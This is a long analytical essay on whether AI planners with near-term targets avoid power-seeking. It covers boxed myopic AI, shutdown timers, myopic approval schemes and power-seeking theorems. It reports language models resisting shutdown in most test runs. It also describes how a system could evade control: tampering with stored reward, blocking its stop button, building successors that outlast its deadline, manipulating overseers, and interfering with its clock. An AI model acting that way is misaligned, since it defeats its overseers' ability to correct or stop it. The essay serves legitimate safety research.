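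The numbers depend on what the system counts as one task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an analysis of AI systems that pursue reward or something close to it, uses "episode" for the set of actions that share a reward. An AI that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to have time to disempower anyone first. If it treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way to score well. Many separate transcripts can also share one reward, which makes the episode longer than any single transcript. A forecast target with a calendar date is less likely to have a longer horizon than expected.

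### Fixing the score before power arrives

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic AI, a design that enforces the deadline physically. The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen, types replies and gives rewards. The system picks actions only to maximize reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps score zero. The system can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the operator leaves. By then the episode's rewards have all been given out, so power outside the room cannot increase them.

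This argument has a gap. The rewards are stored in computer memory, which someone can alter. An advanced system might suppose that the stored number counts, rather than the reward as first recorded, and trick the operator into starting a process outside that later changes that number. Both suppositions fit the system's experience equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory.

Cohen and colleagues respond by making the system favor world-models that use little memory during an episode. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one that tracks it. They prove that, if this holds for all sufficiently accurate models, a strong enough preference for small models makes it almost certain that the system will eventually plan as if outside events had no effect on its reward. The evidence for this assumption is slight. In ten simulated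 control tasks, agents for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks, but Cohen and colleagues do not claim that this settles the matter. The proof also gives no definite guarantee about how the system will plan before that point, and the algorithm would take far too much computation to run.

The same gap exists for parcels. "Parcels delivered tomorrow, as the company database shows them next month" is a target for next month, so a plan could raise it by getting someone to edit the database in the meantime. A near deadline works only if the measurement is also taken soon, or if the target refers to the deliveries themselves rather than the record of them.

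### Power that pays before the deadline

A near target still rewards any power that a system can gain and use before the deadline. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a paperclip maker that considers threatening people unless they help it. The threat works better if the system first blocks access to its stop button, so the system has an indirect reason to control the button, even though its planning model contains no direct reason. Threats can work within hours. Carlsmith points out that a very capable system can do a lot of harm in a short time, and that what counts as a safely short time will change as more becomes possible within it. A system that works a hundred times as fast as a person can do in ten minutes what would take the person nearly 17 hours.

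Proponents reply that a deadline still limits the scale of the problem, and that developers can shorten it as systems become faster. Many steps in a takeover, such as moving goods or building a following, do not speed up just because the planner does. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* adds that a planner with a short horizon would be at a disadvantage in an all-out fight, since people could exploit its failure to look ahead. It would also be easier to oversee, because overseers would not have to anticipate long plans.

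I find the reply convincing for systems whose speed and access we understand well, but a deadline that was safe for one model may not be safe for its successor.

### Trade and imitation

Other people and systems may have goals that extend past the deadline, and they may offer help before it in exchange for benefits after it. The laundry system could set up a second AI that lasts for years and gathers resources, then promise those resources to someone who helps fold shirts in the next ten minutes. At the depot, a van company might offer ten free vans tonight in return for exclusive rights to the depot's business for twenty years. The selection rule would accept because the vans raise the forecast for tomorrow's deliveries. A chain of systems with short, overlapping deadlines could have a similar effect if each one trades with the next.

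Davidad accepts this exception and says his scheme does nothing to prevent it. A time limit avoids creating new reasons to seek lasting power, but it doesn't remove reasons that already exist in the system's environment. Such trades are limited in practice, though, because keeping a promise after the deadline adds nothing to the target. A careful partner will therefore want a binding commitment beforehand, and the system has to arrange it within its ten minutes. That is enough time to sign a contract, but probably not to set up a second AI that can reliably gather resources for years.

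Redwood Research raises a more speculative version, in which an AI helps a future AI take over because it expects the winner to reward it afterward. This could motivate a system that values reward no matter when it arrives. But if the target is the number of parcels delivered by tomorrow night, a reward given after that can't increase it.

Imitation can also bring in distant aims. Suppose the target is how closely tonight's decision matches what an experienced manager would do. Experienced managers plan years ahead and sign leases, so the best match may be to sign, even though the comparison happens tonight. Davidad's reply is again limited to saying that the deadline adds no reason to avoid shutdown beyond those the people being copied would have had. On that view, copying an ordinary depot manager is fairly safe, unlike copying someone ruthless. There is a larger dispute about how many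 other near targets contain distant goals.

### Doubt about the time

A system may be unsure whether the deadline has passed or whether its own shutdown worked. If the penalty for still running is large, doubt about the shutdown can give the system a reason to keep control of events. For example, it might build something that outlasts it and makes sure it is off.

Davidad's proof assumes a way of shutting down that is certain to work, but no real machine is perfectly reliable. Suppose shutdown fails one time in a thousand. With C = 100, the folding robot's penalty is 1,000 shirts, so the expected loss is one shirt, which justifies about a minute of extra precautions. With C = 1,000,000, the expected loss is 10,000 shirts, and the robot should spend all ten minutes on precautions. Davidad's answer is to avoid demanding more certainty than the machine can deliver. In this example, that means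 keeping C well below 1,000, where the expected loss equals the value of the whole task.

Critics replied that a robot which finishes early has no other use for the remaining minutes, so it will take precautions for even a tiny gain. Davidad agreed that it would probably help to combine the timer with a rule that picks whichever good enough plan uses the least energy.

Without the penalty, the score doesn't depend on whether shutdown worked, but doubt about the date still matters. If the robot thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its clock is a day fast, it expects 14.4 more minutes of folding, on average, after the apparent deadline. That is more than the ten minutes it is sure of, so a plan that gives up those ten minutes to secure the possible extra day can score higher.

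Counting output until the clock reads ten minutes would remove this doubt but create a worse problem. Carlsmith notes that an AI could find ways to stop and start its internal clock. With such a target, it would gain from doing so. Davidad argues that a system with his timer would leave its clock alone, because a wrong clock would lead it to run past the deadline and incur the penalty. That holds only if the penalty depends on the real time rather than the clock's reading. In one forum proposal, the system would accept only signed time signals from a space probe launched ten years earlier, which would be very hard to catch. The signatures would prevent forged times, but the system could keep using an old signal unless each action required a fresh one.

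A single forecast is less prone to these problems because the manager can write the calendar date into the question and tell the predictor today's date, and there is no long-running process whose clock could drift.

### Successors without a deadline

A system with a deadline has no particular reason to give one to anything it builds. Suppose the depot's manager can install one of two automatic dispatchers tonight. One stops tomorrow night, and the other keeps maximizing the district's deliveries indefinitely. If they route tomorrow's vans equally well, the forecast is the same for both, and the manager will install the second if it is even a little faster to install.

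Defenders can answer that the target doesn't favor a lasting successor for its own sake, and building one usually takes time away from the task. The timer can also cover successors if the system counts as shut down only once everything it has started has stopped. For a forecast, the manager would subtract a penalty for the probability that any program the plan launches is still running after T. The definition of "shut down" then has to cover copies, scheduled programs and perhaps people hired to carry on the work, because the selection rule will tend to favor any arrangement the definition leaves out.

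### Why world-changing tasks need too long a horizon

Davidad hoped for AI that could end the period of severe risk from AI, but concluded that time limits alone cannot make such a system safe. He argues that any set of actions and time horizon sufficient for saving the world would also be sufficient for taking control of it. The usual reasons for seeking power then apply within the horizon. A system in control could protect its own target, which its designers have probably specified badly, for the rest of the period, and much of the damage would be hard to repair afterward.

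The argument is strongest when the system carries out the whole task itself. To prevent every group in the world from building a dangerous AI, a system must be able to overrule all of them, which is already a form of control. The argument applies less to a system that spends ten minutes answering a question about a vaccine and leaves people to decide over the following years how to use the answer. The answer could change the world without giving the system a long horizon or the means to act on one.

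Large projects can be divided into short tasks like this, but Carlsmith expects competition to push people and institutions to automate more of the work that serves their long-term aims, such as running companies or winning political contests. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose banning developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan over long horizons, and having governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. They want a ban because they think testing such agents is unlikely to reveal the danger.

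### Short deployments and renewal

A long project can also run as a series of short deployments. In one version, which davidad endorsed, operators run a system for a set time, after which it pauses by default. People then review what it has done and either end the project or start another period with a new time limit. They can shorten the periods as systems become more dangerous, which trades some usefulness for safety. The pause has to interrupt training as well, because if rewards from the next period also train behavior in the current one, the system can learn to choose actions for their effects after the pause.

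For the depot, each renewal would be a new question with a new date. Tonight's forecast covers only tomorrow's parcels, so persuading head office to renew the selection rule would not raise that forecast. The timer also gives a system no reason to prevent a restart, because the penalty depends only on whether the system is off at the deadline. However, repeated renewal may reintroduce longer-term aims, and a plan can do harm that appears only after its deadline.

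The architecture in davidad's draft uses this pattern at two levels. A top-level system works on broad plans and hands most tasks to narrower systems with much tighter time limits. People decide whether to redeploy the top-level system, and that system decides whether to redeploy the narrow ones. A person could hardly make all these decisions, since a single system renewed every ten minutes would need 144 decisions a day.

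This moves the hardest question to the top-level system. Davidad has described its time limit as a matter of days, but the draft also allows the system's founders to choose "some number of decades". A limit of days could rule out many slow routes to power, while a limit of decades leaves time for nearly all of them. The main benefit of a limit that long would be that whatever control the system holds is supposed to end. For safety during those decades, the draft relies on formal checks of the system's plans against a detailed model of the world, and on stakeholders who review each plan before they deploy it.

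## The case that near targets often carry distant goals inside them

The argument for near deadlines assumes that nothing after the deadline can change the score. That holds for the number of parcels delivered tomorrow, but many numbers that someone can read off tomorrow are estimates of what will happen later, such as a share price, a credit rating or a boss's opinion of a plan. With a target like that, the selection rule ranks actions largely by their expected distant effects, even though the target date is near.

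### Tomorrow's share price

Suppose the parcel company is publicly traded, and the target is its market value at the close of trading tomorrow. In the standard account, investors value a company at the total profits they expect from it, with each year's profit discounted for the wait. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $10 million due in t years is worth $10/1.05ᵗ million today.

One candidate action would add $10 million a year to profits forever, starting in year 5. In millions, it raises the value of the shares by

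10/1.05⁵ + 10/1.05⁶ + 10/1.05⁷ + … = (10/0.05)/1.05⁴ ≈ 165

If investors hear of the action and believe in it, the shares are worth about $165 million more tomorrow, although the extra profits are years away. About three-quarters of the gain comes from profits more than ten years off, and more than a quarter from profits more than thirty years off. A 5 percent discount rate means a yearly discount factor of 1/1.05, which gives an effective horizon of 21 years. The target therefore behaves like a discounted total of profits over decades, even though its date is tomorrow.

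An alternative action that saves $100 million once, tonight, would raise the price by only $100 million. The selection rule would pick the action with the distant gain even if that action cost $60 million up front.

The sum is the same whether the extra profit comes from a better sorting machine or from control of every sorting hub in the region. Protecting existing profits also raises the price. Profits of $10 million a year forever are worth $200 million at this rate. If each year brings a 5 percent chance that a regulator shuts the company down before that year's profit arrives, the same profits are worth $95 million. A credible plan to make the regulator harmless would add $105 million to the price by tomorrow evening, even if the plan took years to carry out.

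The price does depend on what investors know and believe by the close. A secret plan adds nothing, while a false announcement adds as much as a true one until someone exposes it. Investors may also expect fines or a public backlash, which would lower the forecast for more aggressive plans. So the target rewards only power that investors believe is real and expect the company to keep. This limit comes from investors' knowledge and expectations, not from the deadline.

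### Choosing one step at a time by Q*

Reinforcement learning has an exact version of the same effect. Write Q*(s, a) for the expected total of all future reward if the system takes action a now, in state s, and the best actions follow. It obeys the recursion behind davidad's time-limited scheme, with a discount factor in place of the deadline:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Q* is itself a forecast. Its target is total future reward, conditional on someone making the best possible choice at every later step.

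A myopic system whose score for the current step is Q* picks the action with the highest Q*. So does a system that plans over the whole future, because the first action of the best plan is by definition the one with the highest Q*. The two systems therefore behave identically in every state, except possibly when actions tie.

The worker who can spend ten idle days on equipment that triples output shows how this happens. With a target date of day 30, the worker faces this choice on the first day:

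| First day | Output that day | Best total by day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 58 |
| Start acquiring equipment | 0 | 60 |

The 58 comes from working for one day and then acquiring the equipment. A worker who maximizes each day's output spends the day working, while one who maximizes each day's score, shown in the right-hand column, starts acquiring equipment, even though both look at only one day at a time.

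Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a 2020 forum post, *Arguments against myopic training*, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a challenge to the value of myopic optimization. Ngo was writing about training. If developers train a system on scores equal to Q*, planning ahead helps it score well, just as in ordinary training, so the short horizon gives no particular reason to expect short-sighted thinking.

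Ngo also argued in the other direction. Any function M(s, a) that scores single actions is the Q* of some reward function, which one can find by rearranging the recursion:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

This converse is less worrying than it looks. One commenter on the post imagined giving every action a random score. Those scores are also optimal for some reward function, but a system that follows them has no tendency to gather power. The rewards in the formula can also depend on the action, whereas the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern rewards for states. A one-step score includes distant goals if it estimates distant value, but the existence of an equivalent reward function doesn't show that it does.

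The result also depends heavily on the phrase "and the best actions follow". Suppose the forecast assumes that somebody who can't operate the new equipment will take over the work. Acquiring the equipment first then yields 20 units by day 30, while working throughout yields 30, so the same one-step rule selects working. Q* is about the most favorable forecast for acquiring power, since it assumes that someone will make the best use of that power.

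### The berry collector

The usual proposal is to score actions by approval rather than by Q* itself. An overseer judges each action when the system takes it, without waiting to see what it causes. The discussion under Ngo's post was mostly about whether approval brings in distant goals the way Q* does.

Rohin Shah, later senior author on *MONA*, agreed with Ngo that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic thinking. He defended approval on different grounds, arguing that a small error in a reward function can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring result, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. His example was a boat in a racing game that learned to circle for points. An overseer judging each move would not have approved of the circling.

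Ngo replied with an example about collecting berries. A reward of one point per berry gives a system reason to gather resources and prevent interference. If an overseer instead approves of whatever should lead to more berries, and judges correctly, the system still learns to gather resources, because resources lead to more berries. Shah answered that an overseer who saw the system trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove, and the system would stop. Ngo thought that an equally observant overseer could penalize the same behavior through the reward.

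That last point seems hasty, because the two methods treat unnoticed plans differently. Under an outcome reward, an unnoticed plan that yields many berries scores well. Under approval, a step earns nothing extra for a purpose the overseer doesn't see. Ngo is right that distant aims still come in under approval, because it rewards every kind of power the overseer thinks worth having. But they come in through what the overseer understands and wants, so the overseer can refuse some of them.

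Alex Turner, lead author of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, raised another objection. He compared two systems. The first maximizes whether he has a fun day. The second maximizes his approval of each action, and he approves of actions he thinks will lead to a fun day. He expected the first to take over the world, but thought the second would do so only if many fairly independent local judgments added up to a dangerous plan. He thought the second might engage in short-term manipulation but probably wouldn't pursue power over the long term.

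Ngo denied that the judgments are independent, since the overseer asks the same question each time. Suppose, for example, that a dangerous plan needs five steps, and the overseer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one. If the errors are independent, the overseer approves all five steps one time in 100,000, but if a single misconception causes all five errors, it happens one time in ten.

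Head office could be in either position. If it judges a van purchase, a lease and a contract against closure only by whether each will raise deliveries over ten years, it may well approve all three and end up with a depot it cannot close. If it also asks whether it could reverse each decision, it will probably reject the contract. Asking varied questions makes the errors less alike but the overseer's job harder.

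Ngo also worried about manipulation. He imagined a system that writes bestselling novels and submits them one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can influence the overseer much. To judge whether the opening is good, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the rest contains propaganda in favor of AI, an overseer who predicts it in detail also reads it, and may be persuaded by it and score the opening more highly. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that one could guide skilled work. For example, an overseer of rocket construction has to know which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later.

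He conceded that there might be a level of detail that is enough for rockets but not for propaganda. One way engineers find it is to approve a drawing first and then check each bolt against it. Checking the bolts requires no prediction. All the judgment about distant outcomes happens when the drawing is approved, and several people can take their time over that.

### Where approval gets its foresight

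In the 2020 discussion, Shah suggested that an overseer could watch a whole run before scoring its actions. Ngo pointed out that this brings back the original problem, because a series of actions could manipulate the overseer into admiring the final state, and an overseer who credits everything that led there would approve the whole series.

*MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") agrees with Ngo on this detail but defends approval in general. The system maximizes only the score for its current step, which includes an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves later prospects. The overseer may base this estimate on any kind of prediction, but not on what actually happened afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such a system has an incentive to influence its current score but not later ones. It therefore still has a reason to win over the overseer who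 scores the current step.

They also rank six ways of producing the estimate, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer scores a step | Plans that can score well |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the system carries on | Plans whose point the overseer can see |
| Relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Plans whose point the predictor can see |
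| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real, and scores the result | Also plans that nudge the overseer into completing them |
| Has the system finish the task in a simulator | Plans that work in the simulator |
| Has the system finish the task for real | Any plan that works, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

All six bring in the distant future, but the rows differ in whose understanding limits the plans. In the last row, no one's understanding limits them. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. When they tested approval based on how actions had turned out, the unwanted multi-step plans returned.

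The same target wording can put forecast maximization in several of these rows. Suppose the target is whether head office will approve of tonight's decision tomorrow. If head office uses its own judgment, this resembles the second row. If head office first asks an honest predictor for the ten-year parcel forecast and approves whichever decision has the highest number, this is the third row, because maximizing predicted approval now means choosing the decision with the highest ten-year forecast. Head office might then approve a plan to make the depot impossible to close without ever learning why the plan's forecast was so good.

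### Scoring closeness to an overseer

Evan Hubinger, another participant in the 2020 discussion, proposed scoring the system by how close its answer comes to one the overseer works out themselves, so that nobody has to judge the consequences of the system's answer. Putting propaganda in chapter ten therefore does not raise the score unless the overseer would have written it too.

An ordinary person's answers may not be good enough, so Hubinger had in mind a stronger overseer called HCH, an idealized person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same, and so on. Ngo accepted that his argument about manipulation doesn't apply to a system that imitates HCH, but he doubted that imitation would keep up with other ways of training.

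But the overseer being copied has long-term aims, as the experienced depot manager does, so a perfect copy acts on them too. Abram Demski objected that a system trained to imitate a long-range planner is hardly myopic in a useful sense. He suggested looking at how mistakes spread. Small, unrelated errors in HCH's answers to different questions would do little harm, but a wrong conclusion about human values that feeds into thousands of other answers could do as much damage as a wrong reward function. Hubinger replied that imitating a planner still differs internally from being one. An imitator would reproduce the planner's odd habits, which a system pursuing the same reward directly would drop.

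The argument resumed a year later, when *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (evhub, 2021) proposed a wider plan that relied on myopic systems. John Wentworth raised the main objection, that an action large enough to end the danger from AI needs long-range planning and that a myopic system cannot do such planning. Hubinger, who posts as evhub, accepted the first claim but rejected the second. He argued that a system can reason about the distant future as well as any other while aiming only to produce the answer that HCH would give.

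The commenter dxu thought this left two bad options. A rough copy would lose the planning ability that made the original useful, and an exact copy would keep any tendency to deceive that came with that ability. The proposed answer was to copy only someone who wouldn't deceive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of such plans, responded to a related version by saying that copies faithful enough to trust would arrive many years too late, and that imperfect copies doing vast amounts of work would kill everyone.

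evhub agreed that this was a fair reply to plain imitation, and put more weight on giving the system an objective that covers only its own actions and no state of the world. He cited a proof by Turner that the general tendency toward power disappears for objectives defined over actions and observations. That helps if the objective is something like "give HCH's answer". It doesn't help in general, because Q* is also a score for actions. An objective can mention nothing except tonight's action and still rank it by the next hundred years.

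### A test for near targets

A near target is really near only if its value doesn't depend on expectations about later events. One way to check a company's target for tomorrow is to ask how its value would change if everyone involved learned tonight that the company would close for good in a month.

| Target, dated tomorrow | Effect of the news |
|---|---|
| Whether a proof-checking program accepts a proof | None |
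| Parcels the depot delivers | Small |
| Head office's approval of the wording of a delivery notice | Small |
| Head office's approval of the lease | Large, since the lease pays off only later |
| Closeness to what an experienced manager would do about the lease | Large, since the manager would no longer sign |
| The company's share price | Near-total |

The share price is an extreme case. If a company earns $10 million a year and its shares are worth $200 million in total, tomorrow's profit will be about $27,000, or about one part in 7,300 of that value.

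Parcel deliveries don't pass the test perfectly. Drivers turn up partly because they expect wages at the end of the month, and the van company that lends ten vans tonight does so in return for twenty years of business. Near targets can therefore pass for most actions and fail for a few. To find those few, the manager can run the predictor twice for each candidate action, once with expectations as they are and once supposing that everyone expects the closure. If the selection rule picks a different action using the second set of forecasts, the original choice depended on expectations about later events.

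A target that fails this test may still be safe, but its near deadline isn't enough to show that. Some other reason has to explain why the target won't reward dangerous kinds of power. When the target is approval, that reason is the judgment of whoever gives it. For example, head office can approve of a lease because of its benefits in ten years and still reject any contract that would stop head office from closing the depot.

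### What a truly near target can do

A target that passes may be too weak for the work people want done. The worker who maximizes each day's output never stops to acquire the equipment, and so produces only about a third of what they could have produced that year by giving up the first ten days' output to get it. Similarly, a depot that judges each evening's options by the next day's deliveries would put off van repairs until the vans broke down.

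Ngo expected this weakness to be severe. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from whether it won its games. Ngo estimated that the project would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had needed to understand the merit of each move before rewarding it. Farquhar and colleagues concede much of this. In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think their method would struggle to find such a move, if it found it at all, because no overseer would have seen its value in advance. They accept this limitation because an equally baffling move outside a board game might be brilliant or might exploit a flaw in the score, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

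The weakness affects some kinds of work less than others. Ngo thought his arguments had less force for systems that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. A proof doesn't get better after a program checks it, and the same is mostly true of a translation or a folded shirt. Targets for this kind of work can stay strictly near and lose little, even when the result matters for decades.

Running a company is harder to reduce to such pieces. A manager who sees the vans breaking down will want to add a condition to the target of tomorrow's deliveries, perhaps "and leave the depot in good condition". Good condition is an estimate of what the depot will be able to do later, so the target again depends on the distant future. The manager can still choose who makes the estimate. Investors, through the share price, would count any lasting advantage they believe in, including a contract that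 prevents head office from closing the site, while an inspector with a checklist can count serviced vans and leave out the contract.

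## The case that distant targets need not lead to dangerous power-seeking

Few sceptics deny that extra vans, cash or protection from closure would help a depot deliver more parcels over ten years. They doubt that danger follows, because a system may not pursue everything that would help it, may stop at a modest amount of power, or may be unable to tell which actions will help a decade later. Most of these doubts concern agents with several goals or unknown goals, so they may not apply to a predictor paired with a rule that picks the action with the highest forecast.

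### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate: that power would help achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most arguments support only the first claim, but a warning of catastrophe depends on the third.

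Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. Staying in operation might serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. Predicting whether the agent will resist shutdown requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

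Tests on language models give this some support. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused, citing moral reasons. Shutdown tests are less reassuring. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models found ways to carry on in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* points out that the task involved no serious harm, and that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also telling them how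 to shut themselves down.

Thorstad does not discuss forecast maximization, and his distinction applies differently there. A bare selection rule has no second goal to weigh against the first, so it always selects the most useful action. If robbing a bank is one of the options and leads to the most parcels, even when the forecast includes the police response, the rule selects the robbery.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that many models of power-seeking describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overcome all human opposition but too simple to grasp or respond to the reasons against doing so. The objection is fair for a single mind, but forecast maximization puts the intelligence in the predictor and leaves the choice of action to a separate rule. The predictor may correctly give a 99 percent probability to the statement that most people would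 condemn the robbery, but the selection rule is one line of code that does not use that probability.

However, the rule can pick only from its list, so Thorstad's point that AI systems can understand morality may still apply to the system that proposes the candidates. A language model with ordinary scruples will seldom propose a robbery, but those scruples give less protection as someone requests more proposals in search of a good plan. Suppose one proposal in a hundred involves a dangerous way of gaining power. A list of 200 independent proposals then has an 87 percent chance of including at least one dangerous proposal, and the rule will pick it if it has the highest forecast.

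The separation weakens another defense. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* compares a well-behaved AI system to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do serious harm, so a system that cares about harm has a reason to stop. An honest predictor would also use that evidence. But if head office orders the depot to close because its fuel tanks are leaking into a river, the forecast of parcel deliveries if the depot stays open falls only by the number of deliveries the leak would prevent.

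### How much power

Avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues concern keeping options open, which a system could do without taking control of anyone. Disempowering people might even reduce the system's options. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who notes that disempowerment could leave the system with fewer agents to interact with.

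When the target is known, the forecasts determine how drastic an action the selection rule picks. For example, the manager of the depot with a 5 percent chance of closure at the start of each year might have two ways to reduce that risk. Keeping honest, orderly accounts would cut it to 1 percent a year. Seizing control of head office would eliminate it, but a failed attempt would close the depot at once. The table ignores all other drawbacks.

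| Target | Expected parcels with good accounts | Parcels if the seizure succeeds | Chance of success the seizure needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year's total | 1.45 million | 1.46 million | 99% |
| Ten-year total | 13.8 million | 14.6 million | 95% |
| Fifty-year total | 57.1 million | 73.0 million | 78% |

This supports the sceptics for the two nearer targets. Good accounts already provide most of the benefit of protection, so the seizure would add little and risk a great deal. Over fifty years, though, even a 1 percent yearly risk adds up, and the seizure becomes worthwhile at a much lower chance of success. The rule also has no threshold above which an outcome counts as good enough. If the predictor gave the seizure a 96 percent chance of success, the rule would choose it for the ten-year target to gain an expected 1.4 percent more parcels.

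### When nobody knows the goal

Turner and colleagues count reward functions and find that few favor shutdown, because it is a single state that the system can never leave. Thorstad raises another objection by replacing that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the system can move around but never leave, and does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favor going there by the same counting method.

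If that result is right, teaching AI systems about Dreamland is an easy safety measure. Anyone who finds the result absurd, because a sensible system would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, must also give up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the idea that power is useful for most goals, but he shows that it may predict little. Like Turner and colleagues, he finds that agents with unknown goals tend to choose one position over another when it offers all the same options and more. Most real choices, however, open some options and close others.

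His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows the expected value of each position to two agents.

| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
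| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best case. Which position an agent is more likely to choose therefore can't be predicted without knowing more about its goals. Tarsney proves that, as a result, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents will do.

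Tarsney makes an exception for absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Most agents would want it unless their prospects were already very good or seeking it meant giving up too much. But in a world with many strong competitors, like the present one, nobody is close to having such power, and pursuing it is risky. An agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any topping that one of them suggested, so that each has complete power over the order.

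Once a user writes down the target, the goal is known, so the rule can compare any two actions whether or not one of them brings more power. Dreamland delivers no parcels, so the rule will never rank it above an open depot, however many states Dreamland has.

Tarsney's two kinds of agent are still useful for judging targets. Suppose the manager could bid for control of all the region's sorting hubs, and that success would guarantee the target event while failure would rule it out. If the event is "this depot is still open in ten years", and ordinary management gives it a 99 percent chance, bidding makes it more likely only if the bid has more than a 99 percent chance of success. If the event is instead "this depot is the busiest in the world in ten years", and ordinary management gives it a chance of one in a thousand, any bid with a better chance than one in a thousand is an improvement.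 Strong competitors make bids for power less likely to succeed, which should deter a system with a modest target. A system with a very ambitious target may try anyway, and a failed attempt can still do a lot of damage.

### Whether anyone can plan ten years ahead

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that the distant future is too unpredictable for superior intelligence to help much in planning for it. Forecast errors grow with the horizon until no method beats a simple rule of thumb. Detailed computer models of the weather, for example, are most useful for forecasts days to weeks ahead.

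Barak and Edelman find a similar pattern in careers. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2, although the executives went on to earn three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will make a much better engineer than chief executive, and that a company run entirely by AI would probably have no great advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. The career figures are weak evidence for this, because companies also choose executives for experience, contacts and temperament. Selecting for several qualities at once produces a lower average on each than selecting for that one alone, even if they all help.

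A small calculation shows how forecast errors affect the selection rule. Suppose the true effects of two actions on the target differ by 1, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two errors has standard deviation σ√2, so the rule picks the better action with probability

Φ(1/(σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

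| Standard deviation of each error | Chance of picking the better action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 20 | 51% |

If the error is 0.5 for tomorrow's target and 20 for the ten-year one, the rule is nearly always right for tomorrow's target but right only slightly more than half the time for the ten-year one. With the ten-year target, it would be bad at seeking power and equally bad at everything else the manager wanted from a distant target.

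Barak and Edelman don't treat gaining power as a special case, but there are good reasons to think it is one. The result above depends on the two actions being almost equally good. With errors of 20, the rule picks the better action 64 percent of the time if the true difference is 10, and 96 percent of the time if it is 50. But actions that gain power often have large effects on distant targets. In the earlier discounting example, the lease added more than 20,000 times as much to the ten-year total as a night of overtime.

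Many errors also affect every forecast alike. A predictor that overestimates how many parcels people will send in ten years will do so for every candidate action, so the mistake largely cancels out when the actions are compared. If the two errors of 20 have a correlation of 0.999, the rule picks the better action about 87 percent of the time, even when that action is better by only 1.

Most importantly, a predictor can forecast that power will be useful without forecasting how anyone will use it. Suppose that in year seven the depot will face one of five equally likely problems, such as a flood, a strike or a fuel shortage. Preparing for one of them saves 100,000 parcels if that problem occurs and none otherwise. A cash reserve saves 70,000 whichever problem occurs. If the predictor can identify the coming problem, preparing for it has a higher forecast than holding cash. If it can't, each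 preparation has only a one-in-five chance of being the right one, so its forecast falls to 20,000 parcels saved, well below the 70,000 for cash. Uncertainty about the future can therefore make general resources more attractive than specific preparations.

Forecast errors are more likely to lead to a bad choice when there are many candidate actions. Suppose one action would raise the target by 50, another 999 would change nothing, and each forecast has an independent error of 20. The highest forecast among the useless actions will typically be about 65 too high, so the useful action will get the highest forecast overall only about a quarter of the time. A well-calibrated predictor would largely avoid this problem. If it cannot tell good ten-year schemes from bad ones, it will give them all nearly the same forecast as doing nothing, because such schemes seldom make a lasting difference. An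 action with a well-known general benefit, such as building up capital, would then get a noticeably higher forecast.

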